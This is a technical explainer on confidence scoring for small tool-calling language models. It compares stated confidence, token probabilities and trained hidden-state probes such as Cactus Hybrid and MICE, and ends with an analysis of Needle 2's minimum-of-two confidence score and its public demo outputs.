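In larger models, stated confidence can be good enough for deciding which cases to escalate. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this in April at the education company Khan Academy, using 2,100 decisions about whether a student's conversation with a chatbot showed understanding of a particular math point. Three people judged each case, and the majority view served as the label. A small model returned a JSON object with a brief reason, a true-or-false judgment and a confidence from 0 to 100. Burleigh named the confidence field `3_Confidence` so that the model would write it last.

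When the confidence was below a threshold, a larger model from the same company made the decision. The table shows agreement with the human majority as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Small model | AUROC | Different values used | Threshold | Share escalated | Kappa, small model | Kappa, with escalation | Kappa, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
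| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 13 | 0.77 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.757 | 36 | 0.80 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 3 | 0.99 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

The Claude combination cost 76% less than using the large model for everything, and its loss of agreement was small enough to be due to chance. Haiku's low scores did identify weak decisions, with a kappa of 0.21 on the cases it escalated and 0.83 on those it kept. The larger Claude model did better on the escalated cases but reached only 0.47, so most of the difficulty remained.

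GPT-5.4-nano's stated confidence was too low on average, and nearly half of its decisions went to the expensive model. Burleigh's target was agreement within 0.02 of the large model's, but Gemini's three values were so close to 1 that no threshold met it.

A low score in this study was anything below 0.77, 0.80 or 0.99, depending on the model. Even where the human graders disagreed with each other, mean stated confidence was between 0.77 and 0.98. Software that escalated only when the score was below 0.1 would have escalated almost nothing.

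These models are small only in comparison with their companies' flagships, and their sizes are not public. Burleigh places models of 1 to 8 billion parameters well below them, and even an 8-billion-parameter model is nearly 180 times the size of Needle 2. Burleigh also cites an earlier benchmark of models in that range, in which trained probes and a score based on token probabilities were better than stated confidence for choosing which cases to escalate.

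### Reading the probability of "yes"

When a model writes its confidence as a number, the text shows only the number it chose. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to writing "0.9" and 0.05 to writing "0.3" for one call, but 0.55 and 0.45 for another. With greedy decoding, it writes 0.9 both times, although the probability-weighted averages are 0.87 and 0.63. The probabilities available to the engine therefore contain information that the text leaves out.

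The probabilities of the rating tokens may add little information. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to choose a number. Most of the probability was on the token for the highest rating, so reading the probabilities would not have removed the overconfidence.

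A simpler method is to ask the model a yes-or-no question, so that it doesn't have to write a number. Before three models answered a question, Nguyen asked them whether they were confident they could answer it correctly, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. Nguyen compared this score with the mean log-probability of the finished answer and with a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled questions, which used features of the question but not the model's answer.

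| AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | Mistral-7B, exam questions | Average of the three, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.714 | 0.650 | 0.678 | 0.782 |
| Self-assessment | 0.562 | 0.614 | 0.638 | 0.703 |
| Trained classifier | 0.665 | 0.644 | 0.676 | 0.546 |

The classifier, trained on exam questions, was barely better than guessing on trivia. The self-assessment carried over better but did worse than the log-probability throughout. Nguyen is inconsistent about which version of the self-assessment prompt produced the 0.562 for Qwen, but the best version reached only 0.599. Averaging the self-assessment with the log-probability also did worse than the log-probability alone on all three models.

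Using even the best of these scores to decide which questions to escalate improved accuracy only slightly more than random selection would have. On the exam questions, the local models averaged 35.8% correct and the cloud model 78.7%. Sending the 40% of questions with the lowest log-probabilities to the cloud raised accuracy to 55.8%. Sending a random 40% would have raised it to about 53%.

The three models have 7.2 to 8 billion parameters, 160 to 180 times as many as Needle 2, and were answering factual questions. In Ye and colleagues' test on tool calls, the self-check also did worse than token probabilities.

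*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of smaller models. The researchers asked each model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of the affirmative option as its confidence score. On three sets of questions, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral had AUROCs of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.65. GPT-4.1 had 0.71, 0.62 and 0.64, although it was right much more often. In this test, model size therefore made little consistent difference to how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

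However, Ministral's mean token log-probability, with AUROCs of 0.57, 0.63 and 0.70, did about as well as its self-check. More elaborate methods, which sampled four answers and asked the model about them, reached 0.74 on the third dataset. Kapikiran and colleagues base their conclusion about size on the best of nine methods for each model and dataset. They chose the best method after seeing the results, so the scores are somewhat higher than a developer should expect. Their smallest model is 67 times the size of Needle 2.

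### How the type of tool changes the number

A tool's result can make a model more or less confident in a wrong answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (ACL 2026), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues gave the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 either a search tool or a program that runs code. They compared the model without a tool, with a tool and instructions for using it, and after training to use the tool. The table shows the model's mean stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three setups.

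| Tool and test | No tool | Tool with instructions | Tool with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool provides. A search nearly always returns some text, whether or not it answers the question, while faulty code often produces an error message. This is plausible, but the search tests used factual questions and the code tests used mathematics, so the kind of question may also have contributed. Code reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it, and the model still stated a confidence of about 0.87 to 0.89 on answers that were all wrong.

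A home device probably resembles the search tool more than the code tool. If the model sets the wrong room's lights to 30, the controller still reports success because it carried out the command. The model could then state a higher confidence score after seeing that report than it would have before the call ran. In any case, the system has to decide whether to unlock a door before the call runs, when it has no feedback.

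### Tying the number to correctness

Training can give a stated number more meaning. Xuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. One of their rewards combined correctness with the Brier score. With q as the stated confidence:

reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward for a wrong answer = −q²

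At q = 0, both rewards are 0, so a model can avoid every penalty by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC for detecting errors on Natural Questions rose from 0.60 to 0.94, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%.

Xuan and colleagues then changed the reward so that a right answer always earned at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0. Accuracy rose slightly to 46%, the AUROC was 0.70, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.30. They tested models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, about 67 to 156 times the size of Needle 2, and say it is unclear how the pattern changes with scale.

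A simpler method is to fine-tune the model on examples that include suitable confidence values. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli ran the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ten times on each of 2,000 trivia questions. Each training example paired the most common answer to a question with a confidence based on how many of the ten were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all.

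The planned version of the experiment failed. Cacioli had kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the confidence values were high, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli included all the questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774, though accuracy dropped from 57% to 50%. The second version was unplanned, so it needs replication.

Even then, the model almost always wrote either 5% or 95%. Answers with a stated confidence of 5% were right 22% of the time, and those with 95% were right 77% of the time. The low score was a useful warning, but answers that received it were right over four times as often as the stated 5%.

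Teaching a tiny model to fill in a `confidence` field could fail in the same way. Fine-tuning data for tool calls usually contains only correct calls. If every example has a confidence of 1, the model can predict the field perfectly in training by always writing 1.

### When a stated number is worth using

Stated confidence works through any text interface, arrives in the same response as the answer and requires no training. Burleigh chose it because Anthropic's interface doesn't return token probabilities and OpenAI's doesn't return them for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4. Repeated sampling would have used up the savings from the smaller model. For hosted models, a confidence field is easy to try and sometimes works well.

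On a phone or a thermostat, the developer often controls the engine and can make it return token probabilities, so a score that the model states in text is much less useful. The smallest model in these studies has 0.5 billion parameters, 11 times as many as Needle 2. The results for models under 2 billion parameters give little reason to expect a useful score from one as small as Needle 2.

A developer who still wants to try stated confidence can first screen it on about a hundred unlabelled requests. Cacioli's screening method rejects a score if it takes fewer than three different values, or if more than 95% of the values fall on the same side of 0.5. If the score passes, the confidence field is worth adding only if, on the product's own labelled calls, the score ranks correct calls above wrong ones better than the token probabilities do.

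## Scores from a trained head

A model's hidden state may contain information about its errors even if the model can't write a useful confidence value. A trained head, or probe, is a small network that uses this state to estimate whether the output is right. It adds little computation, and the model doesn't need to have learned what "confidence" means. Needle 2 has such a head, which the launch post *Needle2* describes as based on an earlier product, Cactus Hybrid. According to Cactus Compute, the engine reports the lower of the head's estimate and the probability of the call's tokens.

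### Fitting a head

To fit a head, a developer needs access to the model's hidden states and a set of labelled outputs.

1. Run the model on tasks with known answers and label each output right or wrong.
2. Record the hidden state at one or more layers for each output.
3. Fit the head to predict the labels from the hidden states. The model's own weights stay frozen, so its answers don't change.
4. Test the head on outputs that it did not train on.

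At run time, the engine applies the head to the hidden state of each new output. The simplest head is a logistic regression, which Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, used to detect wrong tool calls:

P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one learned weight for each number in it, and b is a learned constant. If the sum w · h + b is 0, the head estimates a 50% chance of an error. A sum of 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%. Needle 2's hidden state has 512 numbers per token position, so such a head would have only 513 parameters.

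A call has many tokens, each with its own list of numbers. EleutherAI's *attention probes* describes taking the last token's list or averaging all the lists (mean pooling) as the usual ways to reduce them to one. An average can hide a problem at one position, just as the mean token probability can hide one doubtful brightness value. Attention pooling learns which tokens to give more weight.

### What the hidden state can add

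Token probabilities reflect only the part of the hidden state that affects the choice of the next token. When someone says "turn on the tv", masking can give `lock_door` a high probability, but the hidden state may still contain signs that the request was about a television. A head trained on many mismatched requests could learn to detect these signs.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found that hidden states can support a better confidence estimate than the model's own probabilities. Post-training, which turns a plain text predictor into an assistant, made their models overconfident. On a set of trivia questions, the mean token probability of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an expected calibration error of 0.173. Without using any right-or-wrong labels, they fitted a linear map from its final hidden states to those of the original text predictor, then computed probabilities with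 that predictor's output layer. The error fell to 0.039. On the harder Natural Questions, it fell from 0.453 to 0.249, which is still poor.

Some failures are predictable before the model writes anything. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a logistic regression on hidden states from the end of the prompt. The regression predicted which tasks a model would fail without a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on six models.

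A result like this may reflect the difficulty of the request more than anything about the model, since some requests are harder than others. Wu and colleagues found that a separate text encoder, given only the request, identified the right tool about as well as the hidden state did. A developer can check for this by training a classifier to predict errors from the words of the request alone. If it does as well as the head, the hidden state isn't improving the prediction.

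The head also learns whatever rule produced its labels. If a strict-match rule marked "lounge" wrong whenever the reference answer was "living room", the head will give "lounge" a low score, even though the call would dim the right lights.

### Cactus Hybrid on Gemma 4 E2B

Cactus Hybrid adds a head to Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, 44 times as many as Needle 2. The head's score determines whether the device answers a request or sends it to a larger model in the cloud. The head has 68,000 parameters according to Ndubuaku's *Cactus Hybrid* and about 65,000 according to Cactus's documentation, roughly 0.003% of the model in either case.

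The head reads one intermediate layer. A normalisation step puts the numbers on a common scale, a projection shortens the list for each token, attention pooling combines the lists into one, and a small network computes P(wrong) from the result. The score that developers receive is

confidence = 1 − P(wrong)

A score near 0 is a warning of an error. According to Cactus, the head ships as eleven extra arrays of weights beside an unchanged copy of Gemma. It covers the first 1,024 tokens of an answer, far more than a typical tool call needs.

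Cactus trained the head on text and images, then tested it on 12 benchmarks that were not in its training data. The table compares the head's AUROC, averaged over three runs, with that of token entropy.

| Benchmark | Task | Head | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Text, multiple choice | 0.770 | 0.697 |
| MMLU-Pro | Text, multiple choice | 0.771 | 0.692 |
| ARC-Easy | Text, multiple choice | 0.888 | 0.655 |
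| ARC-Challenge | Text, multiple choice | 0.834 | 0.646 |
| GSM8K | Text, written answers | 0.782 | 0.731 |
| MMBench | Images, multiple choice | 0.840 | 0.435 |
| ChartQA | Questions about charts | 0.779 | 0.615 |
| DocVQA | Questions about documents | 0.781 | 0.512 |
| MMAU | Audio, multiple choice | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| GigaSpeech | Speech | 0.876 | 0.343 |
| Earnings-22 | Speech | 0.839 | 0.323 |
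| LibriSpeech | Speech | 0.822 | 0.427 |
| Mean | | 0.814 | 0.549 |

The head scores higher than entropy in every row, but much of its average lead comes from the image and sound benchmarks. On the five text benchmarks, which are the better guide for tool calls, the head averages 0.809 and entropy 0.684, a gap about half as large as in the overall means. Entropy is also not the strongest baseline, since the product of token probabilities did better than sampling-based entropy in most of Ye and colleagues' tests on tool calls.

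On the three speech benchmarks and MMBench, entropy is worse than guessing at identifying wrong answers, because right answers tend to have higher entropy than wrong ones. A system that escalated high-entropy answers would tend to escalate the right ones. Cactus's explanation is that high entropy often means the model is choosing among several valid answers.

The speech results are also the best evidence that the head has learned something general, because its training data contained no audio. They don't rule out surface-level explanations, although Cactus concludes that they do. A hard question or a noisy input could change the hidden state in similar ways whether it arrives as text or sound, and a head could use those changes without measuring anything specific to the answer.

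Most of the benefit doesn't depend on the head's design. Cactus replaced parts of it and measured the mean AUROC again:

| Head | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention pooling and small network | 0.814 |
| Mean pooling and small network | 0.781 |
| Mean pooling and logistic regression | 0.773 |
| Token entropy, no head | 0.549 |

Logistic regression alone provides about 85% of the improvement over entropy. Attention pooling helps more on some tasks, adding 9 points on MMLU-Pro and 6 on MMAU. For short tool calls, a developer could reasonably start with logistic regression.

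### Smaller weights, more escalation

Quantisation changes the model's weights and so its hidden states. Cactus used the same head at 16, 4 and 3 bits per weight and measured how many requests the system had to send to the cloud to match the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap cloud model.

| Bits per weight | ChartQA | MMBench | LibriSpeech | GigaSpeech | MMAU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
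| 16 | 15–20% | 30–35% | 25–30% | 30–35% | 30–35% | 45–55% |
| 4 | 25–30% | 40–45% | 35–40% | 40–45% | 35–40% | about 90% |
| 3 | 40–50% | 50–55% | 55–65% | 50–55% | 50–55% | – |

According to Cactus's documentation, escalated requests go to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger cloud model than Flash-Lite, but according to its launch post and product page, they go to Flash-Lite itself. Matching Flash-Lite is easier when a stronger model answers the hard questions, so the percentages depend on which description is right.

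The rise at lower precision has two possible causes. A quantised model makes more mistakes, so the system would have to escalate more requests even if the head ranked them perfectly. The head may also rank them less well. Both happened on MMLU-Pro at 4 bits, where the local model got only 28% of the questions right and the head's AUROC fell towards 0.5. Cactus attributes the fall in AUROC to the model itself, because a broken model's hidden states contain no signal of correctness.

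That should worry anyone using a very small model on hard requests, such as those in DroidCall and Seal-Tools, most of which Needle 2 gets wrong. The Gemma result means that good separation on easy tasks doesn't guarantee good separation on hard ones. A head can still work when accuracy is low, because a model's errors on hard requests can be detectable from its hidden states. Cactus also trains Needle with its 2-bit rounding in place, so precision doesn't drop suddenly after training.

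Cactus notes that the head adds little over random selection once more than half of the requests go to the cloud. Escalation can also make results worse. Gemini Pro did worse than Flash-Lite on DocVQA and GSM8K, so sending requests to Pro on those benchmarks wasn't worthwhile, whichever requests were chosen. Cactus ran all of these tests itself, and none of the 12 benchmarks involves tool calls.

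### MICE and the value of a tool call

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study presented at the NAACL language-technology conference, tested this kind of score on tool calls. Its "model-internal confidence estimators" (MICE) are based on how a call develops from layer to layer, rather than on a head fitted to the raw hidden states.

Subramani and colleagues first used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to each intermediate hidden state to show the tokens the model would have written if it had stopped there. When Llama 3 8B had to find the date one year after 15 October 2022, layers 5 and 15 gave gibberish, layer 25 gave fragments such as "October", and the final layer, 32, gave a call to `add_date`. The researchers expected a call that formed gradually to be more reliable than one that changed drastically in the last few layers.

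To measure this, they compared the text from each layer with the finished call using BERTScore, a similarity measure based on a separate language model. For Llama 3 8B, this gave 31 similarity scores. A 32nd number was the product of the call's token probabilities, excluding formatting tokens. They trained two classifiers on all 32 numbers to predict whether the call was right. One used logistic regression, and the other used a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees.

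Subramani and colleagues tested three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 50 tools from the STE dataset, whose requests and reference answers are synthetic. They used 1,500 requests for training, 750 for choosing settings and 750 for the final test, and counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

They judged the scores by a smoothed version of the expected calibration error and by a new measure, expected tool-calling utility. Running a right call earns 1 credit, running a wrong one loses L credits, and withholding a call earns nothing:

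utility = (right calls run − L × wrong calls run) / all requests

If a call has probability p of being right, running it earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is positive when

p > L / (1 + L)

The system should run calls that score above 0.5 when L = 1, and above 0.9 when L = 9. Suppose ten calls each have an 80% chance of being right, and eight of them are right. Running all ten earns 6 credits if L = 1 but loses 10 if L = 9. An 80% chance of being right is therefore high enough to run a call that chooses music, but too low for one that unlocks a door.

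The "rescaled" rows below use only the product of token probabilities, corrected by a smooth curve fitted to the training data. The last column averages utility over thresholds from 0 to 1.

| Model | Score | Calibration error | Utility, L = 1/9 | Utility, L = 1 | Utility, L = 9 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Product | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 | 0.001 |
| | Product, rescaled | 0.039 | 0.356 | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.118 |
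| | MICE, regression | 0.037 | 0.356 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| | MICE, forest | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Product | 0.229 | 0.240 | −0.129 | −0.579 | −0.127 |
| | Product, rescaled | 0.032 | 0.239 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| | MICE, regression | 0.050 | 0.239 | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.071 |
| | MICE, forest | 0.032 | 0.248 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Product | 0.312 | 0.231 | −0.209 | −1.528 | −0.458 |
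| | Product, rescaled | 0.027 | 0.233 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
| | MICE, regression | 0.025 | 0.232 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| | MICE, forest | 0.041 | 0.237 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.095 |

MICE and the rescaled product are both well calibrated, so their calibration errors barely differ. On average, though, the forest had significantly higher utility than the rescaled product on all three models. Using the uncorrected product was dangerous for high-risk tools, because it led to so many wrong calls that making no calls would have been better.

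The absolute gains are modest. On Llama 3 8B, most methods reached exactly 0.356 at the lowest risk, the same as running every call would if about 42% of them were right. A perfect confidence score would then reach 0.42 at every risk level. The forest reached 0.100 at medium risk and 0.024 at high risk, where it withheld nearly every call.

Much of the improvement also comes from correcting the token probabilities. On Llama 3 8B, logistic regression averaged 0.120 with the product as its only input and 0.125 with the layer features added. The forest made better use of the layer features, averaging 0.129 with them alone and 0.144 with the product added.

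The classifiers helped less with new tools. Subramani and colleagues trained them on 49 tools and tested them on the fiftieth, repeating this for every tool. MICE then did about as well as the rescaled product, which had training data from all 50. When the tools were familiar, the forest needed only 300 labelled calls to beat that baseline, so labelling a few hundred calls to an application's own tools is better than relying on a classifier trained on other tools.

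MICE isn't practical for a thermostat in its published form. The model that computes BERTScore is itself far larger than Needle 2.

### Simpler heads on 18 models

Yeats and colleagues tested the simpler approach, logistic regression on the hidden state of a call's last token. They ran 18 models on 750 BFCL requests each and trained a separate head for every fifth layer. Most heads reached an AUROC above 0.80, and the best were in the middle to late layers. Perplexity, which ranks calls in the same order as the mean token log-probability, had an average AUROC of 0.62 on models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 on those with 70 billion.

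The AUROC overstates how useful these heads would be in practice. When set to catch 90% of the wrong calls from the smaller group, the heads also flagged 50% to 60% of the right ones. If a model in that group made 1,000 calls and 850 were right, software that blocked every flagged call would stop 135 of the 150 wrong calls and 425 to 510 of the right ones. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the heads flagged about 34% of the right calls.

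An engine with a grammar would prevent some of the errors, such as broken syntax and text in a number field, but not wrong values. Yeats and colleagues therefore also trained heads to detect only wrong values, using 35,781 requests from another dataset, Glaive. On new requests from Glaive, the AUROC was at least 0.92. When they trained a head on Glaive and tested it on BFCL, or the other way round, the AUROC peaked at about 0.70 to 0.75. Both datasets contain clean, single-call requests, so a real household's requests could differ from a head's training data more than the two datasets differ from each other.

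The heads carried over better between types of error. Some were trained on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, then tested on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong data types. Many still had an AUROC above 0.75, and the same was true when the training and test errors were swapped.

Two other results are less encouraging for Needle. Heads worked better on larger models, and the smallest model in the main analysis has 7 billion parameters, 156 times as many as Needle 2. Heads also scored about 0.05 lower on models trained for tool calls. In the closest comparison, the AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes 3, a tool-trained model from the same base. But 37% of the Instruct model's calls had a wrong data type, compared with 5% for Hermes 3, and a repeated formatting mistake is probably easy to detect. The comparison is therefore weak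 evidence that tool training makes errors harder for a head to detect.

### What breaks a head

A head learns how one model's hidden states relate to that model's errors. Fine-tuning the model can change both the hidden states and the errors. If it changes the hidden state by δ, the sum in a linear head changes by w · δ. A good call with a sum of −2 has a confidence of 0.88. If fine-tuning adds 4 to the sum, the confidence falls to 0.12, even though the call is still good. If the sum rises by 4 for every call, the scores still rank the calls correctly but are badly calibrated. If the change varies from call to call, the ranking gets worse too.

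This is why fine-tuned Needle 2 models return `null` for `confidence`, as the *Needle 2 — Automaticity V9* model did. Fine-tuning Needle uses LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and merges them into the weights, but it doesn't change the head. *Finetuning*, a renamed copy of Cactus's guide, explains that the scores are calibrated for the base model, so the package turns them off for tuned weights. The guide also says that on an older engine, which blocked low-confidence responses, a tuned model could answer "Sorry, I can't help with that" to everything. One would expect this if the old head gave nearly all of the tuned model's outputs low scores.

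THOX compared the exported files from before and after a small fine-tuning run and found that about 32% of the weight values had changed, although the number of exact matches on its test had not. The head's input may therefore change even when accuracy stays the same.

Research on other models gives mixed evidence about how quickly a head goes out of date. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that heads fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. The hidden states still contained the information, and a linear map from the new states to the old ones, plus a constant, restored the heads without any labels. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict a model's success on benchmarks as training continued. On later versions of the model, one kind of probe dropped from an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.56, while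 another stayed between 0.72 and 0.77.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that heads can still work after the model changes substantially. Tsatsos trained heads to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to fine-tuned successors. The direction separating harmful from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC fell by at most 0.015 and sometimes rose.

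Predicting correctness after fine-tuning is harder than detecting harmful requests, because fine-tuning can change whether a model's call is correct but not whether a request is harmful. A model may learn to handle requests it used to get wrong and start failing on others. The Automaticity model, for example, learned to refuse nearly everything. Mapping its hidden states back to the base model's would give the old head input like its training data, but the scores would still reflect the base model's errors. A developer who needs a score for a tuned model should label some of that model's outputs and fit a new head to them.

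A head can also fail on unfamiliar input even when the weights haven't changed. The fine-tuning guide reports correct Spanish calls with a confidence of 0.0 on the base model. Needle 2's tokenizer splits Spanish into about 1.7 times as many tokens as English, so the token probabilities may also contribute to the low scores. Scores can also vary with the size chosen for Needle 3, so a score that works at 20 layers needs a separate test at 4.

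### Whether a model can know that it is wrong

When Cactus launched Hybrid, it claimed to have taught Gemma 4 "to know when it's wrong". One reader of the launch thread objected that this is impossible: "You can only know when you're unsure or inconsistent." A model can be certain of a wrong answer or unsure of a right one. The reader also asked how confident the system was in its confidence.

The objection is a fair criticism of the slogan, but a head doesn't rely on the model to detect its own errors. People or programs label past answers as right or wrong, and the head learns how often answers with similar hidden states were wrong. Another reader replied that, given the experimental data, this is ordinary statistics. Ndubuaku likewise describes the output as an estimate of P(wrong). One can also measure confidence in the score itself by collecting new outputs with similar scores, counting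 how many are right and putting an interval around that proportion.

Part of the objection still holds, because a head that reads the hidden state can't tell a wrong call from a right one if both leave the same state. For example, a speech recognizer may transcribe "bedroom" as "bathroom", and the model then produces a valid call for the wrong room. A score of 0.9 would be reasonable for calls that share that hidden state as a group, but it wouldn't help catch this error.

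A third reader argued that an accurate score would make escalation unnecessary, because the software could rerun the small model until it got a high score. This works only if the model sometimes produces a right answer. On a request that it always gets wrong, each attempt is another chance for the head to give a wrong answer a high score. If the head does this for 10% of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of it happening at least once in ten attempts is 65%.

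## What a near-zero score tells you

Needle 2's response has one confidence field, but the engine computes two numbers to fill it. One comes from a trained head that, according to Cactus Compute, scores the full prompt together with the call the model has just produced. The other is the decoding probability of the call's tokens. The engine reports the lower of the two:

confidence = min(head score, token probability)

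| Head score | Token probability | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A call with a reported score of 0.03 may therefore have a head score of 0.95. The token probability can be low only because several wordings were acceptable or because the call is long. Length matters less if the engine averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, but the model card doesn't specify the method. The head's score falls when the request and the call resemble errors in its training data. A developer might want to handle these cases differently, but the response contains only the lower of the two numbers.

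### Why the lower of two calibrated scores is too low

Cactus Compute describes the head as calibrated. Even if the token probability were also calibrated, the lower of the two scores generally would not be. In this invented example, each score takes only two values, and there are 100 calls for each combination.

| Head score | Token probability | Right calls out of 100 | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
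| 0.9 | 0.9 | 98 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 82 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 82 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 18 | 0.5 |

The head and the token probability are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 calls the head scores at 0.9, 180 are right, and of the 200 it scores at 0.5, 100 are right. But the reported confidence is too low at both values. Calls reported at 0.5 are right 61% of the time (182 of 300), and calls reported at 0.9 are right 98% of the time. A reported confidence of 0.5 also covers both calls that are 82% likely to be right and calls that are 18% likely to be right.

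The minimum of two calibrated scores is too low on average unless the two scores are always equal. Each score's average equals the model's accuracy, so if the scores ever differ, the average of their minimum is below the accuracy. In the example, the minimum averages 0.60 and the accuracy is 70%.

Taking the minimum has a limited effect near zero. Suppose both scores are calibrated and each puts 100 calls below 0.1. At most about 10 calls in each group can be right. The minimum is below 0.1 for every call in either group. Accuracy across these calls is highest when the two groups share the same 90 wrong calls but have different right ones, which gives 20 right calls out of 110, or 18%. If a developer tests a large number of calls and finds that 30% of those below 0.1 are right, taking the minimum can't be the whole explanation, and at least one of the two scores must be too low. The token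 probability is a plausible candidate, because Ye and colleagues found that the product of token probabilities was underconfident on larger models.

Taking the minimum of the two scores makes sense if a wrong action is worse than an unnecessary escalation. A call passes a threshold only if both scores pass it, so Cactus Compute says the failure mode is "escalation, not wrong execution". Suppose a model makes 100 calls, 64 of them right, and each score alone would pass 90% of the right calls and half of the wrong ones. With one score, the software would run 18 wrong calls and escalate about 6 right ones. If the two scores' errors are independent, using the minimum would cut the wrong calls run to 9 but raise the right calls escalated to about 12.

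Needle's two scores come from the same model, so their mistakes probably overlap, and the rule would prevent fewer wrong actions than if the mistakes were independent. Some wrong calls also score high on both, so the rule makes wrong actions less common but can't prevent them all.

### The outputs on Hacker News

Readers of the August 2026 thread that Ndubuaku started posted these results from the public demo. For the "warmer" request, one reader posted the call, and another repeated the request and reported the score.

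| Request | Output | Confidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "HN" | Lock the front door | 0 | Wrong, since no tool fits |
| "potato" | Lock the front door | 0 | Wrong, since no tool fits |
| "I'm hungover" | Lock the front door | 0 | Wrong; the reader hoped for dimmer lights |
| "do not lock the door" | Lock the front door | 0 | The opposite of the request |
| "make it as dark as possible" | Set the living room thermostat to 72, cooling | 0 | Wrong tool |
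| "Make it a little warmer in here" | Set the thermostat to 65, cooling | 0 | Right tool, wrong direction |
| "turn on the tv" | Lock a door called "tv" | 0.0158 | Wrong tool |
| "set lights on" | Turn on the bedroom lights | 0 | Right function, but nobody mentioned the bedroom |
| Call the cable company | No call | 0.4096 | Right refusal |
| Set the living room to 70 degrees Fahrenheit | 70, heating | 0.4536 | Right temperature, unrequested mode |
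| Set the living room to 70 degrees Celsius | 70, cooling | 0.6045 | Wrong, since the tool takes Fahrenheit |
| Classify a sarcastic remark about appreciating silence | "Positive" | 0.82 | Wrong |
| Set the living room to 70 degrees | 70 | 0.8517 | Right |
| "Unlock my doors" | No call | 0.9492 | Right if the tool can only lock |

Seven of the eight near-zero calls in the table are plainly wrong, which is enough to reject one reader's guess that a score near 0 marks the right calls. But the table can't show how often such calls are wrong in normal use, because people typed nonsense to see what would happen and were more likely to post a funny failure than a correct call.

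For "HN", the low number probably came from the head. Needle writes a short line of reasoning before the call, and here it wrote that no door was mentioned and that it would default to the front door. Because the reasoning already mentioned the front door, "front door" probably had a high token probability in the call. The head, however, compares the call with the prompt, where nothing suggests a door.

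"Set lights on" is harder to judge. Needle 2 is supposed to use only values the request gives evidence for, so by that rule the call is wrong and a low score is appropriate. If the call is judged by its effect instead, it is right whenever the user wants the bedroom lights on, which would be 25% of the time in a home with four equally likely rooms.

A developer can't sensibly read a confidence of exactly 0 as a probability in that case. Other scores in the thread have up to four decimal places, so if the 0 comes from rounding, the original value was below 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Checking a probability that small would require tens of thousands of labelled calls.

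The thermostat results show that a high score can also be misleading. The reader had described the temperature argument as degrees Fahrenheit, so a request for 70 degrees Celsius needed either a value of 158 or a refusal. Needle 2 copied the 70 and scored that call higher than the one for the Fahrenheit request. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would have run the Celsius call and escalated the Fahrenheit one.

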